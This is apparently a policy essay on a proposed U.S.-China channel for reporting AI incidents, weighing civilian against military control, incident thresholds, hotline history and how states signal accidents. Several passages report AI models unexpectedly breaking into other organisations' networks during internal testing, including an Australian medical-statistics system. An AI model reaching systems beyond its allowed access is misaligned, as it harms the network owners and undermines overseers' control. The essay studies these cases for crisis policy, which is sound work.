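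Elmgren and Koh had suggested a different arrangement for the channel before the September summit. The State Department would lead for the United States, with CAISI as its technical adviser, because the department already runs the American end of a centre that exchanges nuclear notifications with Russia. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the internet regulator, or the regulator would host the channel itself. Elmgren and Koh want civilians in charge because governments tend to suspend military contacts first when relations sour.

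Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes talks that include the military, with subgroups for military and civilian matters. The proposal is modeled on a 1998 agreement under which the two countries' navies and air forces hold regular talks on safety at sea. A civilian channel is more likely to stay open during a political quarrel, but the incidents most likely to cause fighting will usually begin in the military. Two linked channels, set up so that the civilian one stays open if the military one closes, would be safer than either alone.

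#### What counts as an incident

The two governments have not published a threshold. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They would exclude hostile acts that one state attributes to the other.

A case from 2026 shows how hard it is to apply a definition that covers only incidents that endanger people. During an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government system for medical statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The incident was unintended and crossed a border, but it endangered no one, so Washington would not have to mention it under this definition. Yet Chinese officials would surely want to know that American models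 were getting into government networks by accident, if only to avoid mistaking the next such entry for espionage.

The other case involved China directly. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report last spring. The intelligence report falsely said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The headline goes further than the facts, since boarding a ship need not lead to war, but Beijing would have had to decide whether the Americans had made a mistake or wanted a confrontation. The definition seems to cover the event, because an AI system's error put lives at risk, but it is much less clear that anyone would have reported it.

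#### Whether the people who know may call

Only a few people at Special Operations Command and in the intelligence agencies would have known that a language model had produced the false report. To warn China, they would have had to persuade their superiors to disclose a classified mistake about a Chinese ship to Chinese officials, through a channel run by other departments. The PLA would face much the same problem if one of its drone swarms malfunctioned. A 2024 article in Lawfare describes a scenario in which an American swarm loses contact with one of its drones in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the PLA that the drone's behaviour was unintended. If the channel were civilian, the military would have to ask another department to make the call.

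If five offices must clear a warning and each does so with probability 0.8, only about a third of warnings would get through.

The other side also has to interpret silence. If a Chinese network failed, Beijing might think a deliberate American attack and an escaped American model were equally likely causes. If Washington would report a third of such accidents and would never report an attack, silence would lower Beijing's probability of an accident only from 0.50 to 0.40. If Washington would report 90 per cent of accidents, silence would lower it to 0.09. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of an attack when the channel is dependable, which gives officials who dislike the channel a reason to keep it slow.

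Authorizing officers in advance would help more than better equipment. Each leader could allow a named duty officer in the army and another in the main intelligence service to send a short factual notice within an hour, without clearing it elsewhere. They might report only that a system had malfunctioned, roughly where, and that nobody had intended it. Neither government has announced such a rule.

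### The record of the military hotlines

Washington and Beijing set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a line between their defence ministries in 2008. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence line was not used during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or during the balloon incident. A call on it requires 48 hours' notice, and an AI incident could be over by then.

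China's silence on crisis lines is partly deliberate, since some Chinese officials argue that the lines encourage American ships and aircraft to take risks near China's coast. Divided authority probably contributes as well, since an officer who answers may have nothing to say until the party leadership has agreed on a position. An American caller cannot tell the two kinds of silence apart, and may mistake an officer's wait for instructions for hostility.

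The Washington-Moscow hotline, which opened in 1963, has a better record. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, so that they would not take the flight for an intervention. The message worked because the White House knew what the aircraft were doing, controlled them and could send the message itself. A Treasury-run channel for AI incidents would have none of these advantages if the incident involved a military system.

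Routine use might overcome some of this. Elmgren and Koh want the two sides to exchange technical information regularly, so that the staff know one another before a crisis. The September agreement does include regular talks, but both governments describe these as exchanges of views about risks and benefits, which is different from reporting an urgent fault.

### When leaders plead disunity

If a government accepts that another state's agencies may act without their leaders' approval, those leaders can order an act and then blame a rogue officer or, now, a rogue AI model. Biddle reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their software unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks during internal testing. A government caught deliberately breaking into a foreign power station could cite such cases to make a false claim of an accident more believable.

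Pakistan provides an older example. In February 2004 the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear weapons technology abroad and said he had acted without the government's permission. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him in person. Khan may have hidden some of the trade from his superiors. But the government gave up nothing by pardoning him, and if it had wanted to show that he had deceived it, it would have had good reason to let outsiders question him.

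A claim of accident is thus another signal, and one that a guilty state can easily send. If a state would claim an accident with probability 0.95 when it was true and 0.6 when it was false, the claim raises the victim's belief that it was an accident from 0.50 to 0.61. The state might also shut down the model, hand over logs that the victim can compare with its own records, and pay for the damage. If an honest state would do all of this with probability 0.5 and a guilty one with probability 0.05, because the logs would expose it, the victim's belief would rise to 0.91.

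Under international law, a state usually can't escape responsibility by saying that one of its agencies acted without approval. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they disobeyed orders. A PLA unit's AI attack would therefore be China's act whether or not Xi knew of it. This means a state gains nothing by claiming disunity, at least where compensation is concerned.

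Treating every accident as an attack would go too far, because no government would then admit to an accident. A state that is harmed could instead demand the same repair whatever the cause, and use the explanation only to decide how far to trust the next promise. It could also keep a record of the accidents, since real failures of coordination should hurt a government's interests about as often as they help them. The Chinese balloon, for example, hurt Xi's interests when it led Blinken to postpone his visit. If a state's accidents nearly always affect its rivals' networks and never its friends', its claims of disunity become less believable each time.
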